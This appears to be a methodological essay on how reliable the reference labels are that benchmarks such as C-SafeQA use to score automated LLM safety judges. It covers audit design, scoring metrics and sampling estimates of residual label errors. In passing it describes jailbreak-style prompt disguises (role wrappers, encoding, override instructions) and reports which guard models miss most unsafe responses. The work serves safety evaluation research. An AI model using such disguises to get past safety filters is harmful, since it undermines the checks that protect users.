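# The reliability of policy-grounded reference labels for testing automated safety judges

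## Reference labels, safety policies and automated judges

A safety benchmark for language models consists of a fixed set of prompts and a method for deciding which of a model's responses are unsafe. In much recent work, that method is an automated judge, another model that reads each response, usually along with the prompt, and labels it safe or unsafe. The tested model's score is the share of its responses labeled unsafe. Some judges are general-purpose language models given a written rubric. Others are guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, which are classifiers trained specifically for this task.

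Automated judges make mistakes, and anyone who relies on their scores needs to know how many and what kind. The usual method is to run the judge on responses that are already labeled and count the mismatches. The reference label is the one the benchmark treats as correct. If it is wrong, the benchmark counts a judge's correct label as a mistake.

### Why models judge models, and who checks them

The main reason for using automated judges is cost. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of model evaluation and safety, attributes the shift to model judges to the prohibitive expense of human evaluation at the scale of current systems. For example, C-SafeQA, a Chinese benchmark from 2026, holds 37,660 responses, which would take one reader about sixteen working weeks at one minute each. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) adds that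 human annotation carries ethical risks. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or solely on the proportion of responses that pass or fail. According to the review, the "truth value" behind such scores is typically an automated labeller or a model acting as judge.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a small check of four automated judges against human labels. Two of its authors labelled 200 responses without knowing which model had produced each one, how that model was trained, or what any judge had decided. After settling their disagreements, they had 112 unsafe responses and 88 safe ones. The best judge, GPT-4o-mini, matched these labels on 93% of responses, with a margin of error of roughly 3.5 points at this sample size. It missed harm more often than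 it flagged safe responses as harmful, so the harmful-response rates in the study's main results are slightly too low.

A judge that performs well on one kind of content may not perform well on another. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges better at recognising explicit harm such as violence than at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

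If a second model checks the first, the second model needs validation too. Ulurmak and Kurban describe this as a recursive validation problem and point to evidence that model judges may favour the outputs of related models. They conclude that agreement among model judges is not sufficient validation. Yet some benchmarks settle labels by such agreement. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), three guard models read each response, which counts as unsafe when at least two of them flag it. The vote provides no evidence that the majority is right. If one of those models were later tested against these labels, its score would partly reflect agreement with its own votes. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, which introduced C-SafeQA, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) advise benchmark maintainers against using the same models to create references and to validate them.

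### Risky questions and violating responses

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to open the front door of a neighbour who is on holiday, without a key. The chatbot replies that it cannot help with entering someone else's home, and suggests calling the neighbour, or the police if something inside seems wrong. Although the question is risky, the correct label for the response is "safe" because it breaks no rule.

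Whether a question is risky and whether a response violates the policy are therefore separate matters, and the reference labels record only the second. A question that looks educational or harmless can also draw a response full of operational detail, which Yang and colleagues label unsafe regardless of the question. All the prompts in C-SafeQA derive from risks named in a policy, but 30,116 of the 37,660 responses are labelled safe. A rater who judged each response by its question alone would have wrongly labelled about 80% of the responses unsafe.

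*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren, et al., 2026) states that many safety datasets give a prompt and its response a single safe-or-unsafe label, and that annotators may react to the whole exchange even when told to label only the response. A polite refusal of a harmful request can then be labeled unsafe, and a judge that correctly passes the refusal will appear to have missed a violation.

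### What a policy adds to a label

A label is policy-grounded when it depends on whether the response breaks a written rule, not on the rater's general sense of harm. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call this prescriptive annotation in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In the opposite approach, descriptive annotation, raters report their own beliefs, as in an opinion survey, and the spread of answers is part of the result.

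The same paper reports an experiment in which 60 annotators, randomly assigned to three groups of 20, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. In the group giving their personal views, pairs of annotators agreed on 73.9% of posts on average. In the group given detailed guidelines, they agreed on 93.7%. A control group given only a short definition of hate speech reached 72.5%, no better than the personal-view group, so the gain came from the detail in the guidelines and not from being told to apply a standard. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among many raters (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.20 for personal views, 0.78 for detailed guidelines and 0.15 for the short definition.

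Written rules also let outsiders read the standard, dispute it, and check labels against it. Raters in a survey may disagree because they hold different beliefs, but if they disagree when applying a policy, either someone has misapplied the rule or the rule is inadequate. In return, raters give up the freedom to label according to their own convictions.

Röttger and colleagues concede that no guidelines can fully cover every possible case, and that raters fill the gaps with their own judgement. Buyl and colleagues compare this discretion to that of a court, which must weigh principles that conflict or don't settle the case. But courts build up precedents and face review, while annotators' choices usually go unexamined. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), discussing Buyl and colleagues' results, stresses that annotators disagreed even where all the relevant principles favoured the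 same answer, so the principles they apply can differ from the written ones. That evidence comes from raters choosing the better of two responses under broad principles. A detailed rule about a single response probably leaves raters less discretion, but still some.

Oesterling and colleagues group the causes of annotator disagreement by how to address them. If annotators misunderstood the task, better training and quality control help. If the wording is ambiguous, the policy needs revision. In their example, a ban on "offensive language" leaves unclear whether a teacher may quote such language in a lesson. If annotators hold different values, someone has to decide whose view the policy should express. A majority vote produces a single label in each case and hides the cause of the disagreement.

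Grounding also means that the correct label depends on the policy. *CourtGuard* (2026) re-judged items from existing benchmarks under its own evaluation policy and documented labels that flipped. The paper notes that a flip does not necessarily mean the original label was wrong, since the two policies may rest on different assumptions or draw finer or coarser distinctions. The three guard models that vote in *RAG-Safety-Bench* each follow a different list of harms, so the majority label does not correspond to any one written policy.

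Some recent datasets make the rules explicit. *Poly-Guard* (2025) derives more than 1,000 safety rules from over 150 policies. *SafePyramid* (2026) gives the judge an application's own policy along with the conversation, and covers 3,000 policies and 61,699 distinct rules. Explicit rules are still not the norm. Only 38% of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed explicitly ground their definitions or measures in an established framework, an outside regulation or a societal standard, and this is a looser requirement than basing each label on a written rule.

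### Scoring a judge on 100 responses

Take a benchmark of 100 responses, each with a reference label, and an invented judge that labels them all.

| | Judge says unsafe | Judge says safe | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reference label unsafe | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Reference label safe | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

Prevalence is the share of responses that are unsafe (10 of 100, or 10%). Recall is the share of unsafe responses that the judge calls unsafe (6 of 10, or 60%). The false positive rate is the share of safe responses that the judge calls unsafe (9 of 90, or 10%). Precision is the share of responses the judge calls unsafe that are in fact unsafe (6 of 15, or 40%). Accuracy is the share of all the judge's labels that match the reference (6 + 81 = 87 of 100, or 87%).

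A judge that calls every response safe would match the reference on all 90 safe responses. Its accuracy would be 90%, three points higher than the previous judge's, but its recall would be zero. When most responses are safe, they dominate the accuracy count, so a judge can have high accuracy without detecting any unsafe responses.

Youden's J avoids this by subtracting the false positive rate from recall. The working judge scores 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, and the judge that always answers "safe" scores 0 − 0 = 0. A score of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and negative scores are worse than chance.

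Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two sets of labels after an allowance for chance. The judge and the reference agree on 0.87 of the responses. Two raters who used the label "unsafe" as often as these do, 15% and 10% of the time, but scattered it at random, would agree on 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.90 = 0.78. Kappa is the part of the remaining room that the judge fills:

$$
\kappa = \frac{0.87 - 0.78}{1 - 0.78} \approx 0.41
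$$

Several of these numbers depend on the mix of safe and unsafe responses as much as on the judge. If the same judge were given 50 unsafe and 50 safe responses, with its recall and false positive rate unchanged, accuracy would fall to 75%, precision would rise to 86%, kappa would rise to 0.50 and J would remain 0.50.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give a further reason to prefer J when the purpose of a judge is to compare models. If a model's true unsafe rate is x, the rate that the judge reports is

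$$
y = \text{recall} \cdot x + \text{false positive rate} \cdot (1 - x),
$$

and a difference of Δx between two models shows up as a difference of J · Δx. With the judge in the table, a model that is unsafe 10% of the time appears to be unsafe 15% of the time, and a model at 20% appears at 20%. The true gap of ten points has shrunk to five.

The paper's example compares two judges on 1,000 responses with a prevalence of 8.3%. The first has recall of 0.76, accuracy of 0.85 and J of 0.61, and the second has recall of 0.57, accuracy of 0.90 and J of 0.49. Choosing by accuracy would select the second judge, which preserves less of the difference between models. The paper also simulated 100,000 contests among three judges. Balanced accuracy, which equals (J + 1)/2 and so ranks judges exactly as J does, found the best judge for ordering models 75.2% of the time, against 67.5% for accuracy. The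 size of this advantage is less informative than its direction, because the simulation drew recall and false positive rates evenly from 0 to 1, which hardly resembles real judges. The argument for J also assumes that a judge makes errors at the same rates on every model under comparison. A team that cares most about missed violations may reasonably put recall ahead of J.

Published results show the same problem with accuracy. On the C-SafeQA responses to disguised or otherwise adversarial prompts, Yang and colleagues report accuracy of 82.09% for the guard model WildGuard and 82.74% for another, YuFeng-XGuard. A judge that always answered "safe" would be 79.9% accurate. WildGuard finds 23% of the unsafe responses and YuFeng-XGuard finds 64%, and J is about 0.20 for WildGuard and 0.51 for YuFeng-XGuard.

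All of these calculations treat the reference label as correct. An incorrect label puts the response in the wrong row of the table and changes the judge's score, even though the judge's output is the same.

### What "reliable" can mean

One standard of reliability is expert agreement, which means that qualified people who independently read the same policy and the same response would choose the same label. This is close to the older sense of "precision" in measurement science, which Yu and colleagues define as the stability of repeated measurements. It is unrelated to the precision of a judge's alarms.

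A stricter standard is correctness under the policy, which requires the label to be the one the rule calls for. Experts can agree on a label that fails this standard, for instance when they share a misreading or all react to the question instead of the response. Ulurmak and Kurban make the more general point that a benchmark can reproduce the same score while systematically missing part of what it is supposed to measure. Where the policy has a gap, there may be no correct label under this standard, and a forced choice between safe and unsafe would then be arbitrary.

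The last standard is whether labels are good enough in practice to rank judges correctly. They may be, even if some of them are wrong, but how many errors are tolerable depends on how close the judges are and where the errors fall. On the adversarial part of C-SafeQA, WildGuard and Llama Guard 4 differ in accuracy by 0.02 percentage points, about seven responses in 35,000, so a few wrong labels could reverse their order. But their recall differs by 20 points, or some 1,400 unsafe responses, and scattered mistakes would not close that gap.

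These standards need different kinds of evidence. Blind labelling by several experts tests agreement directly, but it supports correctness only to the extent that the experts interpret the policy correctly. Testing correctness requires someone to trace the label back to a rule, and for responses that no expert read, correctness has to be inferred from the responses that experts did read. Researchers can test ranking by correcting labels and recomputing the judges' scores, or by simulating known kinds of error. Labels can do well on these ranking tests even if many of them are wrong.

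## A construction report: how C-SafeQA labelled 37,660 responses

The number of wrong labels in a benchmark depends first on how its makers labelled the responses. Yang and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese companies SparkShield and iFLYTEK, describe this process step by step for C-SafeQA. They use the same reference labels to measure how often four language models give unsafe responses to Chinese prompts and to score seven automated judges on those responses.

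### From a policy to a set of responses

The team split an internal safety policy into 269 risk points. Each point covers one specific thing the policy treats as a risk and belongs to one of seven broad categories, such as violence and terrorism or risks to minors. For each point, the team prepared a question that tries to elicit the risky content and a statement that asserts it, making 538 base prompts. Reviewers who knew the policy wrote most of these by hand. A small fraction began as machine-generated candidates that reviewers checked and rewrote. None came from real users' conversations.

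The team also left out prompts whose link to the policy was unclear, so every response comes with a known risk point to check it against. This narrows the labelling question considerably and probably makes the task easier than ordinary moderation, where nobody knows in advance which rule a message might break.

Next, the team disguised the base prompts in 21 ways. Ten of the methods wrap a prompt in a role, a story or an instruction meant to override the model's safeguards. Seven hide or encode the risky content so that the model has to reconstruct it, and four change the language, the logical direction or the format of the output. Nine methods work only on the statements and twelve work on both forms, so the number of transformed prompts is

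$$
9 \times 269 + 12 \times 538 = 8{,}877.
$$

Four models (Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, Kimi-K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiniMax-M2.5) then each answered all 9,415 prompts once, with extended reasoning switched off and no external safety filter. A second run might have produced different responses, which limits what the benchmark can show about the models but matters less for testing judges, since each label belongs to a fixed text.

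### Three reference judges, a fourth model and three experts

Labellers decided whether each response crossed the policy's boundary for its risk point. They could label it safe, unsafe or, if they could not settle the case, disputed.

One published example shows how much a label depends on the policy. The prompt is a request for a Chinese translation of a French sentence that praises smoking as a pleasure and dismisses talk of its dangers as a source of panic. The model translated the sentence faithfully and added nothing, and the reference label is "unsafe". Under the C-SafeQA rules, a response that translates, paraphrases or encodes violating content is a violation unless it clearly places the content in a context such as criticism or risk analysis.

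DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.5 served as reference judges and gave the responses their first labels. C-SafeQA then sorted the responses into agreement tiers based on the judges' votes. Each tier has its own source for the provisional label, the label a response carries before expert review, and its own audit rate, the share of responses that experts inspect.

| Votes of the three reference judges | Source of the provisional label | Audit rate |
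|---|---|---:|
| All three agree | Their shared label | 20% |
| Two against one | Opus-4.8 | 40% |
| All three differ | Opus-4.8 | 80% |

When the vote was split, C-SafeQA used the label from Opus-4.8 as the provisional label, regardless of the majority. A response that two reference judges labelled unsafe could therefore be recorded as safe because Opus-4.8 alone labelled it safe, unless it was in the inspected 40%. The last tier is probably small, because three judges can all differ only if one answers safe, one unsafe and one disputed.

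A rule-based program also checked the records for inconsistencies and flagged doubtful cases for another model review or manual inspection, but it did not decide any labels. Some of the responses the experts inspected may therefore have been flagged rather than sampled, and Yang and colleagues do not report how many cases were flagged. They specify random sampling only for the unanimous tier and do not explain how they chose the 40% and the 80%.

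Three safety-review experts carried out the inspections. Each labelled the responses independently before they compared answers. They discussed any unresolved disagreement while consulting the relevant part of the policy, then recorded a final label and a confidence level. The experts' label replaced the models' label in every inspected case. Every tier has an audit rate of at least 20%, so the experts read at least about 7,500 responses. Models alone labelled the rest, which number up to about 30,100.

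The seven judges under test played no part in making the labels, but one of the reference judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, voted on 9,415 responses written by DeepSeek-V3.2, an earlier model from the same developer. If model judges favour the outputs of related models, as Ulurmak and Kurban suspect, these responses may have received slightly lenient labels. The other two votes limit this effect, because if only DeepSeek-V4-Pro votes leniently, the response goes to Opus-4.8.

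### The labels and the judges' scores

The finished set contains 30,116 safe responses, 7,079 unsafe ones and 465 disputed ones, which the binary scores exclude. Almost all of the unsafe responses (7,040) answer transformed prompts, and they make up about 20% of the 35,508 responses to those prompts. Only 39 of the 2,152 responses to base prompts are unsafe, so a single wrong label could change a judge's recall on the base prompts by more than 2.5 percentage points.

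Among the four answering models, unsafe rates over all prompts range from 11.06% for Qwen3.5 to 28.43% for Kimi-K2.5. Scattered label errors could not plausibly close that gap. MiniMax-M2.5's rate of 12.91% is less than two points above Qwen3.5's, a difference of roughly 170 responses, so a modest difference in how the reference judges treated the two models could reverse their order.

The main judge scores cover the transformed prompts only. Youden's J in the table below follows from the published recall and false positive rate.

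| Tested judge | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Youden's J |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.52% | 12.43% | 56.22% | 0.51 |
| Qwen3Guard, disputed counted as unsafe | 60.17% | 14.93% | 50.32% | 0.45 |
| MD-Judge | 46.79% | 7.74% | 60.30% | 0.39 |
| Qwen3Guard, disputed counted as safe | 45.40% | 6.81% | 62.62% | 0.39 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 43.11% | 8.14% | 57.11% | 0.35 |
| NeMo Guard | 25.67% | 5.65% | 53.06% | 0.20 |
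| WildGuard | 23.12% | 3.13% | 64.97% | 0.20 |
| PolyGuard | 43.49% | 68.88% | 13.70% | −0.25 |

YuFeng-XGuard has the highest recall, but it misses about 2,570 of the 7,040 unsafe responses and raises about 3,480 false alarms. WildGuard raises the fewest false alarms but has the lowest recall. Qwen3Guard appears twice because one of its own labels is for disputed responses. Counting those labels as unsafe instead of safe adds 15 points to its recall and 8 to its false positive rate, although its output is the same in both rows.

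These averages combine very different results across transformations, including two on which all seven judges miss most of the violations. Every prompt in C-SafeQA carries some risk, so the false positive rates measure how often a judge flags a safe response to a risky prompt, not how often it would flag ordinary conversation. Yang and colleagues list the lack of harmless prompts among the benchmark's limitations.

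PolyGuard's negative J means that it flags safe responses more often than unsafe ones. On three of the role-based transformations, it flagged between 98.66% and 99.95% of safe responses as unsafe. This could happen if its verdicts depended on the alarming prompt rather than the harmless reply. A scoring script that treated a verdict on the prompt as a verdict on the response would produce a similar pattern. The release includes the raw outputs of all seven judges, so anyone can check for such a fault.

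On the transformed prompts, 625 of NeMo Guard's outputs and 119 of WildGuard's could not be converted into a label. C-SafeQA excluded them from the scores, which is defensible but means that the judges were scored on slightly different sets of responses. Anyone deploying a judge would have to decide how to handle a response when the judge gives no usable answer.

It is harder to tell how much of a judge's score reflects error, because Yang and colleagues gave each judge its own recommended input template. Each judge presumably applied the harm categories it was trained on instead of the C-SafeQA policy. On the smoking translation, YuFeng-XGuard answered safe and MD-Judge answered unsafe. Yang and colleagues treat YuFeng-XGuard's answer as a failure to consider what the translated sentence means, but it may instead be correct under a policy that permits translation. A judge's score on C-SafeQA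 therefore combines its mistakes with the differences between the two policies. That combined score is relevant to a buyer who intends to enforce something like the C-SafeQA policy, but it is less useful for deciding which judge interprets text more accurately.

### What outsiders cannot check

The public release contains each prompt and response, the model that answered, the reference label, the broad risk category, any transformation used, and the outputs of the seven judges. It also includes the code for running the judges. Readers can recompute the scores, or relabel responses under their own policy and compare the results.

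The audit itself is much less visible. Yang and colleagues publish its design but not its results, and five pieces of information are missing:

- how many responses fell into each agreement tier
- how often the experts overturned a provisional label
- how often the three experts agreed before they discussed a case
- whether the experts could see the models' labels while assigning their own
- which of the released responses the experts inspected

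The most serious gap in the published description is the overturn rate, the share of inspected unanimous labels that the experts changed. If it was 1%, a reader could be fairly comfortable with the unanimous labels the experts did not inspect, but a rate of 15% would be a warning. The description is compatible with either. The tier sizes are also needed, because a high overturn rate matters little in a tier of 200 responses and a great deal in one of 30,000.

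C-SafeQA calls the inspection blind, but the only blinding it describes is between the experts. If an expert can see that three strong models all answered safe, they may look less hard for a violation, and the audit would then find fewer errors than a fully blind one. The description neither rules this out nor shows that it happened.

C-SafeQA does not report how often its experts agreed, although its protocol produces three independent labels for each inspected response. Those labels are direct evidence of expert agreement, the weaker standard of reliability. Publishing the average agreement would have taken one sentence and revealed nothing sensitive.

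A marker showing which responses experts inspected would arguably be more useful than any of these summaries. Researchers could score the seven judges on the expert labels alone and see whether the ranking holds. They could also investigate individual conflicts. At present, if several judges flag a response labelled safe in the reference, researchers cannot look up whether an expert read it. The experts' recorded confidence levels would also help here, but they are missing from the released fields too.

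C-SafeQA also withholds the detailed policy, the link between each prompt and its risk point, the prompts given to the reference judges, and the templates and code for the transformations. The stated aim is to let outsiders scrutinise the measurements without giving them a ready-made kit for attacking models. This is a sensible reason to hold back the tools that generate disguised prompts, though the protection is partial because the release already contains all 8,877 finished prompts, each with the name of its method. It is less clear how the policy text or the reference judges' instructions would help an attacker. The reason also does not apply to the audit results, which are a few counts and percentages.

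C-SafeQA presents its labels as policy-grounded, but because the policy is withheld, outsiders cannot trace a label to the rule that is supposed to justify it. They can still ask whether the label seems sensible or whether other readers agree with it. Yang and colleagues claim only that others can reproduce the evaluation from the published records, not that they can reconstruct the labels. They also acknowledge that an audit concentrated on disagreements may miss systematic errors that the reference judges share. Their results cover single exchanges in Chinese under one policy, and they make no claim about judges in other languages or longer conversations.

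### Starting from human labels

Alternatively, people can label first and models can check the labels. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Guarding with Judgment*, built a benchmark for guard models that read images as well as text. It has four labels instead of three: allow, warn, review (meaning that someone must first clarify or verify a fact) and refuse. A safe refusal receives "allow".

For each item, two annotators from a pool of five received the full set of rules and chose a label, without help from a language model and without seeing each other's choice. A language model then assessed the item separately. If the annotators disagreed with each other or with the model, the item went to adjudication. A sixth person and a second language model each proposed a ruling, and the three annotators who had not labelled the item voted between the two proposals without knowing which was the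 model's.

This protocol hides the model's label from the first annotators, so they cannot anchor on it. It also hides which labels came from a model, so the voters cannot defer to a model or dismiss it because of its reputation. C-SafeQA either leaves these points open or does not hide this information. Its experts settle the matter by discussion, which a confident colleague or a visible model label could influence.

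He et al. also publish the counts. The two annotators chose the same label for 23,787 of 27,819 items (85.5%), with a Cohen's kappa of 0.755. Adjudicators received 4,964 items: 4,032 on which the annotators disagreed, and 932 on which they agreed with each other but the model chose a different label. Only 82 of the disagreements between annotators were between "allow" and "refuse". The largest group, 1,468, was between "allow" and "warn", which both let the user have some help. Grouping "allow" with "warn" and "review" with "refuse", as He et al. do when comparing binary guards, leaves 2,283 disagreements, about 8% of the items.

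Those figures show that trained people with the complete rules in front of them can disagree on a noticeable share of items, and that a team can report this without releasing anything dangerous. The figures themselves do not apply to C-SafeQA, which has different labels, rules and material. The approach is also labour-intensive. It took more than 55,000 individual human labels before adjudication began, for a smaller set of items than C-SafeQA. It still misses any error that both annotators and the checking model share.

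### Discarding the cases on which models disagree

*ML-BENCH&GUARD* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) relies on models even more heavily than C-SafeQA does, but anyone can read its policy. Its safety rules come from 17 public regulatory documents, including the EU AI Act and China's measures on generative AI. A language model extracted the rules in the original languages, and legal professionals rated samples at an average of 4.4 out of 5 for faithfulness to the source. The appendix includes the prompts for extracting the rules and for labelling, so an outsider can repeat both steps, at least approximately.

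Five language models then compared each item with its rule. If at least four gave the same answer, that became the label. Otherwise the team discarded the item. C-SafeQA keeps such cases and pays experts to read many of them. Discarding them is cheaper and removes some doubtful labels, but it also removes many of the cases on which a judge is most likely to fail. The scores therefore measure judges only on items where at least four of the five models agreed.

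People sometimes disagree with labels that most models agree on. The first version of the paper reports 94.3% agreement between human annotations and the labels, based on 50 items per language. A later version, retitled *BabelSafe*, reports a fuller check, with 20 items of each of four types in each of 13 language settings and ten annotators per item. Individual annotators matched the label 81.6% of the time overall and 72.6% of the time on responses. The majority view of the ten annotators matched the label for 82.7% of the sampled responses, with ties counted as failures. About 45 of the 260 responses therefore had a label that at least four of five models had chosen but that lacked majority support among the annotators.

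Some of the mismatches behind the 17% figure must be the annotators' mistakes rather than wrong labels, but only someone who knows the regulations well could say how many. The annotators were native speakers recruited online, and the task required no expertise. They had to answer yes or no, while the models could also answer "ambiguous". The responses in C-SafeQA were also deliberately written to sit close to the boundary of a rule.

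Even so, the figures make the judges' scores harder to interpret. In the first version, nine of the eleven existing guard models found fewer than a quarter of the unsafe responses. Some of the responses they missed may be ones that most people would also have called safe, and recall doesn't distinguish these from real misses. The same doubt applies to the unanimous tier of C-SafeQA. Experts read a fifth of the responses in that tier, but the overturn rate, which could resolve the doubt, remains unpublished.

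## Sampling theory: what a partial audit shows about labels no expert read

If experts inspect a randomly chosen fifth of a group of labels and overturn 2% of them, they can infer that about 2% of the other labels are wrong too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) separates what the inspected items establish by themselves from what random selection adds. Without random selection, the inspected items establish little about the rest, which could all be right or all be wrong. If experts read 23% of a benchmark, wrong labels among those they didn't read could still make up anywhere from 0% to 77% of the benchmark. Random selection makes the extremes very unlikely and allows a statistician to calculate the likely error in the estimate.

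### Weights for unequal audit rates

In stratified sampling, an auditor divides the items into groups, or strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. The agreement tiers of C-SafeQA can serve as strata, with audit rates of 20%, 40% and 80%. This table uses the real audit rates and the real total of 37,660 responses, but its tier sizes and error rates are invented because Yang and colleagues have not published the tier sizes or the overturn rates.

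| Votes of the reference judges | Responses | Provisional error rate | Inspected | Errors found | Wrong labels left |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All three agree | 32,011 | 2% | 6,402 | 128 | 512 |
| Two against one | 5,272 | 15% | 2,109 | 316 | 475 |
| All three differ | 377 | 40% | 301 | 121 | 30 |
| Total | 37,660 | 4.2% | 8,812 | 565 | 1,017 |

The experts in this example overturn 565 of the 8,812 labels they read, or 6.4%. That figure overstates the error rate of the provisional labels, because the experts read the worst tier at four times the rate of the unanimous tier. To correct for this, each inspected response is weighted by one divided by its tier's audit rate, which is the number of responses it represents. The weights are 5 in the unanimous tier, 2.5 in the two-against-one tier and 1.25 in the worst tier. Multiplying the errors found in each tier by its weight gives an estimate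 of about 1,580 wrong labels, or 4.2% of all provisional labels.

The weights are valid only for randomly selected responses. A response that C-SafeQA's rule-based program flagged for inspection represents only itself, so its weight should be 1, and a weight of 5 would inflate the estimate. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) describes a similar problem in its own data. Its human-labelled sample depended partly on a judge's predictions, so the paper does not treat the resulting error rates as estimates for the whole population.

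### How many errors remain

Experts correct the errors they find, so the errors that remain are in the uninspected part of each tier. Their expected number is

$$
\text{residual errors} = \sum_h N_h\,(1 - a_h)\,e_h ,
$$

where $N_h$ is the number of responses in tier $h$, $a_h$ is its audit rate and $e_h$ is its provisional error rate. In the invented example this gives 512 + 475 + 30 = 1,017 wrong labels, or 2.7% of the benchmark. Half of them are in the unanimous tier, even though its labels are the most accurate, because that tier is so large and experts read so little of it.

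The audit also shows how precise this estimate is. *Governance by Evidence* (2025), which used a human audit of 1,000 records to correct counts for a collection of 19,405, gives the usual formula for a 95% margin of error:

$$
1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\;\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}} .
$$

Here $p$ is the observed rate, $n$ the number of inspections and $N$ the size of the group. The second square root narrows the margin when the sample is a large part of the group. With 6,402 inspections and a rate of 2%, the margin is 0.34 percentage points without it and 0.31 with it. Combining the uncertainty from all three tiers gives a range of about 900 to 1,130 remaining errors, or 2.4% to 3.0% of the benchmark.

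An audit as large as C-SafeQA's could therefore measure its own residual error quite well, if the experts' labels are right and the sampling was random. Yang and colleagues would only need to publish the tier sizes and overturn rates.

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) reports the equivalent figures for an online shopping dataset. Each of its 12,726 labels records whether a product description supports a stated attribute, such as the colour silver. A program generated the labels, and 21 judge configurations (seven models with three prompts each) voted on them. The majority vote matched the original label for 11,310 items, and the team accepted those labels without inspection. An expert decided the other 1,416.

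An annotator then checked 400 of the accepted items and overturned none of the 100 on which all 21 configurations had agreed, but 12 of the 300 with a split vote (4%). Unanimous items made up 40.8% of the accepted group, so the estimated error in the whole dataset is

$$
0.889 \times (0.408 \times 0 + 0.592 \times 0.04) \approx 2.1\% .
$$

Before the expert review, the estimated error was 9.5% by the same method. The annotator was unsure about six other items, and counting all of them as errors would raise the estimated residual error from 2.1% to 3.0%.

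### What zero errors can prove

Scarinci and colleagues give a 95% interval of 1.0% to 3.3% for the residual error. The interval is too narrow because it treats the error rate among unanimous items as exactly zero, which 100 checks without an error do not show. If a share $p$ of labels is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in $n$ random checks is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. By this "rule of three", up to 3% of the unanimous labels could still be wrong after 100 checks without an error. These labels make up 36% of the dataset, so there could be about 140 more errors, which would add 1.1 percentage points to the residual error.

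Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, faced the same limit. CyberGym tests whether AI agents can reproduce known software vulnerabilities. Ding and Wu had a model assess twice whether the materials for each of its 1,507 tasks were consistent, and the two rounds agreed on 1,400 tasks. Reviewers who could not see the model's labels then checked 90 of these, a sample that deliberately included many tasks labelled inconsistent. They found two errors, a raw rate of 2.2%. Both were in a group of 149 tasks, 25 of which were sampled, so the weighted rate is (149/1,400) × (2/25) = 0.85%, or about 12 of the 1,400 tasks.

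The reviewers found no errors in 40 tasks sampled from the largest group, the tasks labelled consistent. By the rule of three, the error rate in that group could still be as high as 7.5%, which would mean 80 or more wrong labels. Ding and Wu therefore do not treat 0.85% as an upper limit.

Small samples are also a problem when a benchmark reports results for separate categories or transformations. Some C-SafeQA transformations have only 1,076 responses each. At an audit rate of 20%, experts would read about 215 of these, and if they found no errors, the transformation's overall error rate would be at most about 1.4%. But a judge's recall depends only on the unsafe responses and its false positive rate only on the safe ones, and either group can be small. One transformation, which asks the model to extract an answer hidden in the first characters of separate texts, produced 96 safe responses.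 Experts would read about 19 of them at the same audit rate. Even if all 19 labels were right, up to 15% of the 96 could be wrong.

A team that wants to report on individual categories can stratify its sample by category. *DepthBenchCAD* (2026), which examines automated judgments of edits to computer-aided designs, stratified its sample by system, type of edit and automated label. Experts checked 20 records from each combination, or all of them if there were fewer, and the analysis weighted the results to represent the full set. This ensures that the sample includes every combination, but even if experts find no errors in 20 records, the error rate for that combination could still be nearly 15%. An agreement tier may likewise have almost no errors in most categories and a great many in one.

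### Errors that all the reference judges share

Random inspection of the unanimous tier can reveal mistakes that all three reference judges share. Suppose all three treat translation as harmless and wrongly label 200 translated responses safe. All 200 are in the unanimous tier. With a 20% audit, experts would find and correct about 40 of them, and the other 160 or so would keep the wrong label.

The estimate of the total error rate would include these 160 errors, but the benchmark would still contain them. Nearly identical translations would also have opposite labels, depending on whether an expert happened to read them. A judge that applied the policy correctly would lose points on those 160 responses.

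Reading the overturned cases may reveal such a pattern, and the team could then search the uninspected responses for other translations and relabel them. That would probably help more than the 40 corrections. Relabeling would make the original estimate of the remaining errors out of date, so the team would need a new random sample to measure what was left.

### Dividing the experts' time

The best way to divide a fixed number of inspections depends on whether the team wants to measure errors or remove them. The classical method for measuring errors is Neyman allocation, which assigns inspections in proportion to $N_h S_h$, the size of a tier multiplied by how much its outcomes vary. For right-or-wrong labels, $S_h$ is approximately $\sqrt{e_h(1-e_h)}$, where $e_h$ is the tier's error rate. It is small where nearly all labels are right and largest where half of them are wrong. If some tiers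 take longer to inspect, the team should also divide each tier's share by the square root of the time per item, so a tier whose items take four times as long gets half the weight.

To remove as many errors as possible, experts should start where errors are most common. In the invented example, they would find one error per 2.5 inspections in the last tier, one per seven or so in the two-against-one tier, and one per 50 in the unanimous tier. The following table compares four ways to allocate the same 8,812 inspections.

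| Plan | All agree | Two against one | All differ | Wrong labels left | 95% margin |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Same rate in every tier | 7,490 | 1,234 | 88 | 1,212 | ±132 |
| C-SafeQA's rates | 6,402 | 2,109 | 301 | 1,017 | ±117 |
| Neyman allocation | 6,031 | 2,533 | 248 | 982 | ±116 |
| All disagreements, then the rest | 3,163 | 5,272 | 377 | 577 | ±148 |

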